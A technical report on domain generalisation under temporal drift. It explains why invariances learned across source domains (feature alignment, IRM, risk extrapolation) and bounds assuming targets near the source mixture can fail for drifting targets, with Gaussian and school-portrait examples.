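# Why invariance learned across source domains can fail when target domains drift away from the source mixture

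## Domains, drift and three kinds of invariance

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several related sources so that it also works on data from a source it has never seen. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the training data and the data met in use follow the same distribution, but often they do not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, cite a test of 204 image classifiers on photographs collected in the same way as the training set, but a decade later. All of them lost more than 10% in accuracy. A common remedy is to look for an invariant, something that stays the same across all the training sources, and build the model on that. This works only if the invariant still holds afterwards, and it may not when data change steadily over time.

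In an invented example, an archive holds school portraits from the 1930s to the present, and a classifier has to tell from each portrait whether the sitter is a boy or a girl. Over the decades, digital colour replaces film, poses become less formal, and hairstyles change. The developer has labelled portraits up to 1990 and needs a classifier for later ones.

### Domains and the baseline

A domain is a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The portraits of the 1950s form one domain, those of the 1960s another. Any such distribution splits in two ways:

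$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

The factors in the left-hand split are the mix of pictures and the probability of each label given a picture. The factors in the right-hand split are the shares of boys and girls and what the portraits of each look like. Kinds of drift and kinds of invariance differ in which of these four factors change and which stay fixed.

Source domains are the distributions available in training, and a target domain is one the model encounters only afterwards. In domain generalisation, the developer has labelled data from every source and nothing from the target. Domain adaptation is easier because training also includes unlabelled target inputs (here, portraits from the 2000s without their labels). Continual learning keeps updating the model as new domains arrive, so, as *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) points out, it has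 access to the target domain at each time step. Without target data, the developer has to assume that some statistical regularity holds in both training and test domains. According to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), domain generalisation algorithms differ in which regularity they assume and how they estimate it.

The baseline assumes very little. Write the predictor as $w\circ\phi$, where the encoder $\phi$ turns an input into a vector of features and the classifier $w$ turns features into a label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all $n$ source examples and minimises the average loss $\ell$:

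$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(w(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

ERM ignores which decade a portrait came from. Its drawback is that it exploits any correlation that lowers the average loss, stable or not. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, show this with three variables. $X_1$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both inputs gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. If the two source domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, the weight on $X_2$ is 10/11 in one and 20/21 in the other, so pooled training puts nearly all the weight on $X_2$. That predictor does badly in a new domain where $\sigma^2$ is small, or where something outside the system sets $X_2$. Predicting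 $Y$ from $X_1$ alone, with weight 1, is right on average in every domain.

ERM is nonetheless hard to beat. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched or exceeded the state of the art of 2020. On PACS, whose domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM averaged 85.7% accuracy on held-out domains, against 84.5% for the best earlier result they list. Methods that enforce invariance therefore need evidence that they improve on simply pooling the data.

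### How far apart two domains are

Any statement about drift needs a divergence, a number for how much two distributions differ. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event, $\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$. It tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. The $\mathcal H$-divergence is more forgiving, since it considers only events that some classifier $\eta$ in a chosen class $\mathcal H$ can pick out:

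$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[\eta(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\eta(x)=1]\Big|.$$

One can approximate it by training a classifier to tell samples of $P$ from samples of $Q$. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors. The estimate would be close to 2 for portraits from the 1930s and the 2000s, since a classifier could separate them by colour alone.

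The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares several distributions at once. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence (an expected log-ratio of probabilities) from each distribution to the mean of them all, and is zero only when all are equal. One can apply any of these measures to raw inputs, to features, or to the features of one class. None of them can detect a change in how inputs relate to labels when applied to inputs alone.

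### The same feature distribution in every domain

The simplest invariance to ask for is that the encoder's output should have the same distribution in all sources:

$$P_i(\phi(X))=P_j(\phi(X))\quad\text{for all sources } i,j.$$

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced, pursues this with a third network next to encoder and classifier. This domain discriminator $D$ takes the features and estimates which domain they came from. The objective is

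$$E(\phi,w,D)=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}(\phi,w)-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{domain}}(\phi,D),$$

which training minimises over $\phi$ and $w$ and maximises over $D$. The discriminator thus becomes better at naming the decade of a portrait, while the encoder loses whatever made the decade recognisable. A "gradient reversal layer" between the two makes this possible with ordinary gradient descent: it passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.

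Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for domain adaptation, where unlabelled target data form one of the two domains. In domain generalisation, the discriminator can only distinguish the sources from one another. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) analysed this case for $C$ sources in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*. When the discriminator is optimal, the encoder minimises $-C\log C$ plus $C$ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the feature distributions. They proved that this quantity reaches its minimum exactly when all $C$ distributions coincide, a result that covers only the source domains.

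CORAL (short for correlation alignment) does without a discriminator. Its deep-network version, from Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, adds to the classification loss a penalty on the difference between two feature covariance matrices,

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the norm sums the squared entries. The penalty is useless alone, because an encoder that maps every picture to a single point brings it to zero and destroys all information about the label. It is also a weaker demand than the equation above. Covariances do not change when every feature vector in one domain shifts by the same amount, which is presumably why the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested matches means as well. Two distributions can agree in both and still differ in shape.

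### The same feature distribution within each class

Li, Tian and colleagues object to matching overall distributions on causal grounds. In image recognition the object usually causes the picture, not the other way round. Treat each rotation angle of a handwritten digit as a domain: the look of a "4" changes with the angle, and by Bayes' rule $P(Y\mid X)$ then very likely changes along with $P(X)$. Aligning $P(\phi(X))$ gives no assurance that $P(Y\mid\phi(X))$ comes out equal. They ask instead for

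$$P_i(\phi(X)\mid Y=y)=P_j(\phi(X)\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for all } i,j \text{ and every class } y.$$

Their method, usually called CDANN (C for class-conditional), gives each class its own discriminator. For the portraits, one would predict the decade from girls' features and another from boys'. Discriminators for classes with few examples can overfit, so the method adds one that covers all classes together, with each domain reweighted so that every class counts equally. If girls make up 90% of a decade's portraits, each girl's portrait gets a weight of 0.56 and each boy's a weight of 5.

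### The same best classifier in every domain

DANN, CORAL and CDANN are all forms of feature alignment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, lets the feature distributions differ and constrains the classifier. With $R_e$ for the expected loss in domain $e$, it solves

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every source } e.$$

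A predictor that satisfies the constraint is an invariant predictor: given its features, no source would be better served by another final classifier. For squared error or cross-entropy this amounts to

$$\mathbb E_i[Y\mid\phi(X)=h]=\mathbb E_j[Y\mid\phi(X)=h]$$

for each feature value $h$ that occurs in both domains. In the three-variable example IRM's constraint admits $X_1$ and rules out $X_2$. Feature alignment would reject $X_1$ too, because its variance is 10 in one source and 20 in the other.

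Solving the problem as stated would mean finding the best classifier in every source for each candidate encoder. The practical version fixes $w$ at the number 1 and lets $\phi$ output the prediction itself:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_e\Big[R_e(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e(w\cdot\phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The gradient shows whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in domain $e$. If the classifier is overconfident on portraits from the 1950s and underconfident on those from the 1970s, both gradients are nonzero and the penalty grows. Setting $\lambda=0$ recovers ERM, except that the sources may be weighted differently.

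In this definition, "optimal" means optimal within some class of classifiers, a dependence that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) makes explicit. An encoder that outputs a constant can satisfy the invariance constraint when the average label is the same across domains, so the loss term is needed to keep the features informative. Whether the training objective finds the stable features is a separate question, and Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) are pessimistic about it in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*.

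### Why one invariance does not give the others

Suppose the encoder outputs only whether the hair in a portrait is long or short. The table compares an invented reference decade with three others, each of which preserves exactly one kind of invariance.

| Decade | Share of girls | P(long) | P(long given girl) | P(long given boy) | P(girl given long) | P(girl given short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
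| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fashion reversed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| More girls photographed | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| More long hair, same meaning | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When fashion reverses, the overall feature distribution still matches, but the classifier from the reference decade is wrong four times out of five. When the school photographs more girls, the distribution of hair within each sex does not change, but the best guess for a short-haired sitter switches from boy to girl. In the last row, the best classifier stays the same, but both forms of feature alignment fail.

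Forcing alignment on such data can do harm. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two domains that differ only in their class shares: one is 50% positive and the other 90%. A classifier that is perfect on the balanced domain labels half of its examples positive. Aligning the features makes the classifier label half of the other domain positive too, so it gets at least 40% of that domain wrong. (The paper gives the maximum accuracy as 20%, but the arithmetic gives 60%.) Ordinary training on the balanced domain, without alignment, would have transferred without trouble.

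Class-conditional alignment has a similar weakness. Arjovsky and colleagues consider discrete inputs whose distribution varies across domains while a noisy labelling rule stays fixed. The raw input supports an invariant predictor, but for almost every pair of input distributions, no informative encoder produces features with the same class-conditional distribution in both domains.

Fixed class shares remove part of the conflict. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, prove that if all classes are equally common in every source, then sources whose features agree closely within each class also agree closely in their overall features and in the label probabilities given the features. Reweighting the sources can create that balance. The converse fails even when classes are balanced, as the reversed fashion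 shows.

### Drift, and domains in order

Covariate drift is change over time in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. For example, colour film replaces black and white, but any given picture keeps the same label. Concept drift is change over time in $P(Y\mid X)$. If the portraits are so blurred that only the outline of the hair is visible, the probability that a given outline belongs to a girl may be close to 1 in 1955 and much lower in 1975.

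The distinction between covariate drift and concept drift depends on what counts as the input. With sharp pictures, the face determines the label and the concept drift largely disappears, but it returns if an encoder keeps only the hair. IRM in effect searches for features on which the remaining drift is covariate drift, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the two ideas are related. The definition of concept drift is also broader than its name suggests. It includes the change in $P(\text{girl}\mid\text{hair})$ in the decade with more girls, even though nobody's hair habits changed.

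Time puts the domains in order, but none of the training objectives above uses that order. Shuffling the dates of the source decades would not change the losses of DANN, CDANN or IRM, or that of CORAL if it is summed over all pairs of sources. All four methods seek what this report calls fixed invariance, meaning one representation or predictor that is invariant across all sources at once and is then used unchanged on every target. An ordered sequence would permit a weaker requirement, pairwise invariance, which aligns only consecutive domains and lets the mapping change over the sequence.

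Order also determines where the target lies relative to the sources. In temporal domain generalisation, the targets come after the sources and so have neighbours on one side only, whereas a new domain in an unordered collection may fall anywhere among the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results for ERM on rotated handwritten digits hint at the difference. They used six angles from 0° to 75° and held out one at a time. Accuracy was about 99% for each of the four inner angles, but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°. These losses are modest, for targets one step of 15° beyond the training range. A classifier trained on portraits up to 1990 always faces targets beyond the end of its range, and they move further away every year, whereas the usual guarantee for invariant features assumes a target close to some mixture of the sources.

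## The assumption that targets lie near the source mixture

A guarantee for a domain that nobody has sampled has to state how that domain relates to the sources. Several later papers build on the relation that Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, proposed: the target should lie close to some mixture of the sources. To draw from a mixture, pick a source at random with fixed probabilities, then draw an example from it. A box filled with 30% prints from the 1950s and 70% from the 1980s is a mixture of those two decades. The set of all mixtures is the convex hull of the sources,

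$$\Lambda_S=\Big\{\sum_{i}\pi_iD_i\;:\;\pi_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\pi_i=1\Big\}.$$

Here $D_i$ is the distribution of inputs in source $i$. Albuquerque and colleagues define labels separately, with a function $f_i$ that maps each input to its label in that domain.

### The lemma and the theorem

Let the source divergence $\epsilon$ be the largest $\mathcal H$-divergence between any two sources. The lemma states that no two mixtures are further apart than $\epsilon$. To prove it, take mixtures $D'$ and $D''$ with weights $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Both sets of weights sum to one, so for any event $A$

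$$D'(A)-D''(A)=\sum_k\sum_l\pi_k\,\pi'_l\,\big(D_k(A)-D_l(A)\big).$$

By the triangle inequality, the divergence between the two mixtures is at most a weighted average of the divergences between pairs of sources, none of which exceeds $\epsilon$. An encoder that makes a few sources hard to tell apart therefore does the same for all of their infinitely many mixtures.

The theorem extends this to a target $D_U$ outside the hull. Let $\bar D$ be the mixture closest to the target, with weights $\pi_i$, and let the distance to the source mixture, $\gamma$, be the divergence between $\bar D$ and $D_U$. For labels and predictions between 0 and 1, every predictor $h$ in the class satisfies

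$$R_U(h)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_i(h)+\gamma+\epsilon+\min\big\{\mathbb E_{\bar D}|f_\pi-f_U|,\ \mathbb E_{D_U}|f_\pi-f_U|\big\},$$

where $R_i$ is the risk (expected loss) in source $i$, $R_U$ the risk in the target, and $f_\pi=\sum_i\pi_if_i$ the average of the sources' labelling functions. The last term measures how far the target's labelling rule departs from that average. Under pure covariate drift it is zero. The divergences in the theorem use a somewhat richer class of events than $\mathcal H$ itself, namely those on which two predictors differ by more than some threshold.

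Training can lower two of the four terms. Ordinary classification loss reduces the source risks, and feature alignment reduces $\epsilon$. The distance $\gamma$ and the labelling mismatch depend on the target, so they cannot be measured during training. The weights $\pi_i$ also depend on the target, so a developer who knows only the average source risk does not know the weighted average in the theorem, and has to keep the risk low in every source to be safe.

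The term that alignment reduces also turns out to be the most dispensable. Suppose all domains share one labelling rule. Risk is an expectation, and expectations are linear in the distribution, so the risk on the mixture $\bar D$ is exactly $\sum_i\pi_iR_i(h)$. Going from $\bar D$ to the target then costs $\gamma$ and nothing else:

$$R_U(h)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_i(h)+\gamma.$$

The $\epsilon$ appears because the proof by Albuquerque and colleagues compares the target with each source separately rather than with the mixture as a whole. Their corollary for a target inside the hull bounds its risk by $\sum_i\pi_iR_i(h)+\epsilon$, but the risk of such a target exactly equals the weighted source risk $\sum_i\pi_iR_i(h)$, whether or not the sources have been aligned. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of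 the same form that compares the target with a whole mixture and so has no $\epsilon$. This bound is the weighted source risk plus the Wasserstein distance between the target and any chosen source mixture, multiplied by a constant that limits how fast the loss can change. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

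So the bound depends mainly on $\gamma$. The term also appears under a different divergence. *MADG* (Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the theorem with a divergence based on classification margins and arrives at the same sum of weighted source error, $\epsilon$, $\gamma$ and a constant, where $\gamma$ is zero when the target falls in the hull and positive otherwise.

### Gaussian sources and a target that moves away

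A one-dimensional example shows how fast $\gamma$ can grow. Let the classifiers be half-lines, which label everything on one side of a threshold positive. The divergence between two distributions is then twice the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions. For two Gaussians with unit variance and means $\delta$ apart, it equals

$$2\big(2\Phi(\delta/2)-1\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Write $N(m,1)$ for the unit-variance Gaussian with mean $m$. Let the sources be $N(0,1)$, $N(1,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, in order of time, and let the target keep moving to the right. The nearest mixture then always puts its whole weight on the newest source, since any weight on the older ones only widens the gap. The targets at 3, 4 and 6 are 1, 2 and 4 units from $N(2,1)$, which gives values of $\gamma$ of about 0.77, 1.37 and 1.91 on a scale that ends at 2. (The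 richer class of events in the theorem consists of intervals here. It gives the same values, because two Gaussian densities of equal variance cross only once.)

A bound on a loss between 0 and 1 is uninformative once it exceeds 1. With $\epsilon$ included, the bound already exceeds 1 because the sources at 0 and 2 are 1.37 apart. Without $\epsilon$, the risk on the target at 3 is still guaranteed to be at most the risk on the newest source plus 0.77. The targets at 4 and 6 have no guarantee, since the inequality would hold even for a classifier that gets every example wrong.

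Part of this is due to loose constants. In *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) prove a version in which $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ each have a weight of one half, so the three targets contribute 0.38, 0.68 and 0.95. A 95% ceiling on the error rate is still too high to be useful.

Because drift in the example runs in one direction, all the weight falls on the newest source, $N(2,1)$, and the guarantee is the same as it would be without the older sources. Adding an even older source, $N(-1,1)$, leaves $\gamma$ unchanged and raises $\epsilon$ from 1.37 to 1.73. Both Albuquerque and colleagues and Dayal and colleagues conclude from their theorems that a developer should collect diverse sources, because a larger hull is more likely to contain the target. Some evidence from unordered domains supports this. On VLCS, a benchmark that joins four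 photograph collections, Albuquerque and colleagues trained on two sources instead of three, and accuracy on the held-out collection fell for almost all combinations. When the target was Caltech-101, leaving out the VOC2007 photographs lowered the accuracy of both their method and ERM by more than ten points. Fewer sources also meant fewer pictures, so diversity may not explain all of the drop. But diversity helps only if it extends the hull towards the target, and adding portraits from another decade before 1930 would extend it in the wrong direction.

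### A missing guarantee is not a proof of failure

An upper bound above 1 provides no guarantee, but it does not show that the model fails. For example, a classifier might label every input above 1 positive when the true labelling rule is the same in all domains. The classifier is correct on inputs above 1 if the rule makes them all positive, but wrong on inputs above 5 if the rule makes only those between 1 and 5 positive.

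| Target mean | $\gamma$ | Error if everything above 1 is positive | Error if only 1 to 5 is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 1.37 | 0% | 16% |
| 6 | 1.91 | 0% | 84% |

The two rules are almost impossible to tell apart in the sources, because even $N(2,1)$ puts only 0.14% of its mass above 5. Both cases involve pure covariate drift with the same $\gamma$. Under the first rule, the distant targets are easier than the sources, since hardly any of their inputs fall near the threshold, where a slightly misplaced classifier would make its mistakes. Which column applies depends on the labelling rule in a region where the developer has almost no data.

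Some assumption about targets is unavoidable because, as Albuquerque and colleagues note in a footnote, one can construct a distribution on which any fixed predictor has high risk. A theorem in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by covering every learning algorithm, even when there are very few candidate rules. For any set of at least three different rules that assign a yes or a no to each of infinitely many inputs, and any training-set size $M$, there are $M$ inputs from whose correct labels no learner can recover every rule in the set.

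The proof uses three yes-or-no rules. At least two of them must agree on each input. There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training set consists of $M$ of those inputs, both rules produce identical training data. The learner then returns the same answer for both rules, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

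Yang and colleagues require exact recovery of the rule on all inputs, which is much stricter than low average error. But they also argue that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. They say a guarantee depends on both the set of candidate rules and the order in which domains appear. Even with a small model class, a guarantee still needs an assumption about how seen and unseen domains are connected. One such assumption is that targets lie near the source mixture, and whether it is reasonable depends on what "near" means.

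### Between the sources is not the same as a mixture of them

The hull contains only mixtures of the source distributions, so a target whose conditions fall between those of the sources can still lie outside it. For example, a box of prints from the 1950s and the 1980s contains no prints from the late 1960s, whatever the proportions.

In the Gaussian version, $N(0,1)$ lies halfway between $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$ and puts 68% of its mass within 1 of zero. Any mixture of the other two puts only about 16% there, because each component does. The distance from $N(0,1)$ to the nearest mixture is 0.57 for half-line classifiers and 1.13 for intervals, which can isolate the region between the sources. A target in the centre of the range can thus be further from the hull than one that lies a full step beyond its end, like $N(3,1)$ in the earlier example. Denser sources reduce this distance, but they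 are available only for gaps in the past, not for the future. With neighbours at $-1$ and 1 instead of $-2$ and 2, the distance for intervals falls from 1.13 to 0.41.

The mixture assumption is nevertheless sometimes treated as almost a formality. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) assume that the target is exactly a convex combination of the sources, which lets them bound the target loss using only quantities computed from the sources. They concede that the assumption looks restrictive but write that it "generally holds". Their example is Gaussian sources, and they add that a mixture of sufficiently many Gaussians can approximate any smooth continuous distribution.

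Neither argument supports the claim. The approximation result is true, but it relies on choosing the components' means and variances to suit the distribution being approximated. In domain generalisation the components are the sources, which are fixed. No weighting of $N(0,1)$, $N(1,1)$ and $N(2,1)$ comes close to $N(6,1)$, because every such mixture has a mean between 0 and 2. The assumption is especially restrictive for Gaussians. Different Gaussian densities are linearly independent, so a finite mixture of them is never Gaussian unless one component has all the weight. If the sources and target are all Gaussian, the assumption therefore holds only when the target is identical to one of the sources.

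The assumption is plausible when domains differ only in the proportions of fixed groups. If source hospitals differ only in their shares of young and old patients, and patients of a given age group are alike everywhere, then a new hospital whose share of young patients falls between those of two sources is an exact mixture of them. In other settings, a target would be an exact mixture of the sources only by coincidence, because the mixtures of three sources form a triangle in a space of distributions that has a dimension for every possible input.

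Sicilia and colleagues try to widen the reference set so that it takes in distributions between the sources. They fix weights $\varphi_i$ in advance, for example equal ones, and admit any distribution $S$ whose average divergence from the sources does not exceed the source divergence:

$$\sum_i\varphi_i\,d(D_i,S)\le\epsilon.$$

Write $\mathcal O$ for a set of such distributions. The error on the target then satisfies

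$$R_U(h)\le\lambda_\varphi+\sum_i\varphi_iR_i(h)+\tfrac12\min_{S\in\mathcal O}d(S,D_U)+\tfrac12\,\epsilon.$$

The term $\lambda_\varphi$ represents the labelling mismatch. It averages, over the sources, the lowest combined error that a single classifier could reach on that source and the target. Because the weights in this version no longer depend on the target, $\epsilon$ now accounts for the possibility that the developer has averaged the sources in the wrong proportions.

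Any distribution within $\epsilon$ of every source qualifies, including all mixtures of the sources. With Gaussian sources at 0, 1 and 2, every unit-variance Gaussian with a mean between 0 and 2 also qualifies, though hardly any of these are mixtures. With equal weights, the set extends slightly past this range. $N(3,1)$ qualifies because its divergences from the three sources (1.73, 1.37 and 0.77) average 1.29, which is below the $\epsilon$ of 1.37. Its $\gamma$ drops to zero, and the sum of the two divergence terms falls from 1.07 to 0.68. $N(4,1)$, whose divergences average 1.67, does not qualify.

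This extension is limited because the reference set is large only when $\epsilon$ is large, and $\epsilon$ also appears in the bound. The problem shows up in the example that Sicilia and colleagues give to show that the wider set is not empty. Their sources are uniform distributions on the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, and the uniform distribution from 1 to 3 qualifies even though it is not a mixture of them. But the two sources do not overlap, so their divergence is 2, the highest value possible, and every other distribution on the line qualifies too. Half of $\epsilon$ is then 1, so the bound excludes nothing. They also point out that an encoder that pulls the sources together shrinks the reference set, and the target may end up further from it than before.

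### Negative weights

A target can also leave the hull by continuing in the direction in which the sources already differ. Suppose that 20% of the portraits in one decade are in colour and 50% in the next, and that nothing else changes, so colour prints look the same in both decades, as do black-and-white ones. A later decade with 80% colour is then twice the second decade minus the first, which is not a mixture because one weight is negative. A weighted sum whose weights add up to one but may be negative is called an affine combination. Risks combine in the same way as distributions. If a classifier errs on 4% of black-and-white portraits and 14% of colour ones, its error is 6% in the first decade, 9% in the second, and $2\times9-6=12$% in the third.

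Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, turn this into a training principle. They observe that work with several sources often takes test domains to be source mixtures, and they want protection against larger shifts in the same directions. If a predictor has the same risk $r$ in every source, then for any weights that sum to one, however negative some of them are,

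$$\sum_i\lambda_iR_i=r\sum_i\lambda_i=r.$$

In the example, equal risks in the two decades require equal error rates on colour and black-and-white prints, after which the share of colour no longer matters. One version of the method minimises the worst risk over all affine combinations whose weights stay above some negative limit. The more practical version, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the source risks:

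$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

With $\beta=0$, this is ERM on equally weighted sources. As $\beta$ grows, training may raise the predictor's risk in its best domain to make the risks more equal across domains.

The Colored MNIST experiment illustrates the principle under favourable conditions. The task is to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each image is red or green. A green digit belongs to the higher group with probability 80% in one source and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the target. The target is far outside the hull, yet it is an exact affine combination of the sources, with weight 8 on the first and $-7$ on the second. V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on the target, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 22.3% for a method that minimises the worst source risk. Label noise caps the achievable accuracy at 75%. The researchers had tuned the settings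 on the target domain, which inflates the V-REx figure. When they chose the settings on source data only, on four datasets from the benchmark suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, V-REx came within one percentage point of ERM on each. On Colored MNIST, one of the four, V-REx reached 52.1% and ERM 52.0%.

The algebra guarantees equal risk on affine combinations of the sources, but most drifting targets are not affine combinations. For example, twice $N(2,1)$ minus $N(1,1)$ has mean 3, but it gives the region below 0.81 a total probability of $-0.19$. Krueger and colleagues call such objects quasiprobability distributions. They are harmless in training, but no data can come from them. $N(3,1)$, which could produce data, is not an affine combination of the three sources. The classifier in the table above shows that a model can therefore have almost equal source risks and still fail on a drifting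 target. Under the second labelling rule, its risk is between 0 and 0.14% in the three sources, but it errs on 84% of the target at 6. Requiring equal risks also causes problems when some domains are inherently noisier than others, because a model can then meet the requirement only by predicting badly in the clean ones. Krueger and colleagues report that their method does poorly in that situation, where IRM succeeds.

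### How much harder extrapolation is

Most people in the field assume that ERM interpolates well but extrapolates badly, and that extrapolation is much harder. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) set out to prove or refute this. They define interpolation as generalizing to mixtures of the source domains, and extrapolation as generalizing to affine combinations of those domains with bounded negative weights.

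If the learner chooses a predictor once and an adversary then picks the worst target, preparing for mixtures of the sources is nearly the same task as preparing for affine combinations of them, because in both cases the learner has to consider only a finite list of targets. A weighted average of risks is never larger than the largest of them, so no mixture is worse than the worst single source. The worst affine combination has the largest possible weight on the source with the highest risk and the most negative weight allowed on every other source.

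They therefore study a repeated game. In each round the learner picks parameters $\hat\beta_t$, the adversary picks a combination of the sources, and the learner suffers the expected loss $f_t(\hat\beta_t)$ and finds out which combination it was. The measure of success is regret, the gap to the best single predictor in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\hat\beta_t)-\min_\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta).$$

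If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed predictor.

For mixtures, with a strongly convex loss, no algorithm can keep worst-case regret below the order of $\log T$, even if it knows all the sources in advance. Refitting by ERM on all domains seen so far achieves that order, so no other method can improve on pooling the data by more than a constant factor. Affine combinations can subtract one convex function from another, and the result may not be convex. In the counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues, one source has loss $\beta^2$ and the other $\beta^4+\beta^2/(2\alpha)$, where $-\alpha$ is the lowest weight allowed. The adversary can combine them into $(\tfrac12+\alpha)\beta^2-\alpha\beta^4$, which rises as $\beta$ moves away from zero and then falls without limit. The adversary plays this function when the learner chooses a $\beta$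 near zero, where the loss is far higher than at a large $\beta$, and plays $\beta^2$ when the learner chooses a $\beta$ further out. Against such an adversary, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

Regret can grow slowly against a weaker adversary that must fix its whole sequence beforehand, but achieving this is NP-hard, because an efficient algorithm could also approximate the largest set of mutually unconnected points in a network, which is impossible unless P equals NP. Ignoring computing time, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves it. Extrapolation is therefore exponentially harder to compute, although the number of domains a learner needs grows only moderately.

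These results make the folk belief about difficulty precise, but they contradict the part about ERM. ERM with noise achieves the optimal worst-case rate in both games, so invariance has no advantage there. But the games are easier than the portrait classifier's problem, because the learner updates after every round and the adversary never leaves the affine span of the sources, so a target like $N(6,1)$ does not arise. The learner is also compared with the best single predictor for the entire sequence, which is a weak benchmark under steady drift because that predictor may be poor in every decade.

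### Distance in inputs and distance in features

The distances so far have been between distributions of raw inputs, but the theorem also applies to features, with the encoder's output in place of $x$, and this can change $\gamma$ greatly. Suppose that each input has two parts, a signal $s$ with the same distribution in every domain and a nuisance $u$ whose mean is 0, 1 and 2 in the sources and 6 in the target. Measured on raw inputs, $\gamma$ is at least 1.91 if the classifiers include thresholds on $u$. An encoder that returns only $s$ gives all domains the same feature distribution, so both $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are zero however far $u$ moves. Converting all portraits to greyscale similarly removes the shift caused by the arrival of colour film, but it leaves the drift in hairstyles and poses.

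An encoder that removes the drifting factor thus brings the target back into the hull, which is the best argument for hoping that alignment helps beyond the sources. Albuquerque and colleagues tested for this effect on PACS, a dataset with four image styles. They trained an encoder with one discriminator per source, each trained to separate its own source from the rest, and then measured how well new classifiers could tell the domains apart from the encoder's features. Most pairs of sources were closer together than under ERM, except when photographs were the held-out domain. In most cases the held-out domain was also closer to the sources, although it was never used in training. Average accuracy on held-out domains rose from 71.6% with ERM to 73.6%. In both cases, they used the held-out data to choose the best model.

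The measurement is encouraging but indirect. It gives distances from the held-out domain to single sources, not to the nearest mixture, and the four styles of PACS have no order along which a fifth could lie further out. A small $\gamma$ in features also gives little assurance if the encoder has discarded something that the label depends on. If $u$ helps determine the class, domains that shared a labelling rule in terms of $s$ and $u$ no longer share one in terms of $s$ alone, so discarding $u$ reduces $\gamma$ but increases the labelling mismatch. Sicilia and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding gap in their own version, where $\lambda_\varphi$ may grow when the encoder changes the features, but they assume that it stays small.

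In the example, someone knew that $u$ was the nuisance and designed the encoder by hand to remove it. A trained encoder has to learn to remove $u$ from sources in which it ranges from about 0 to 2, and it can cancel $u$ in that range without cancelling it at 6.

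## Representations aligned on the sources may not stay aligned on a drifting target

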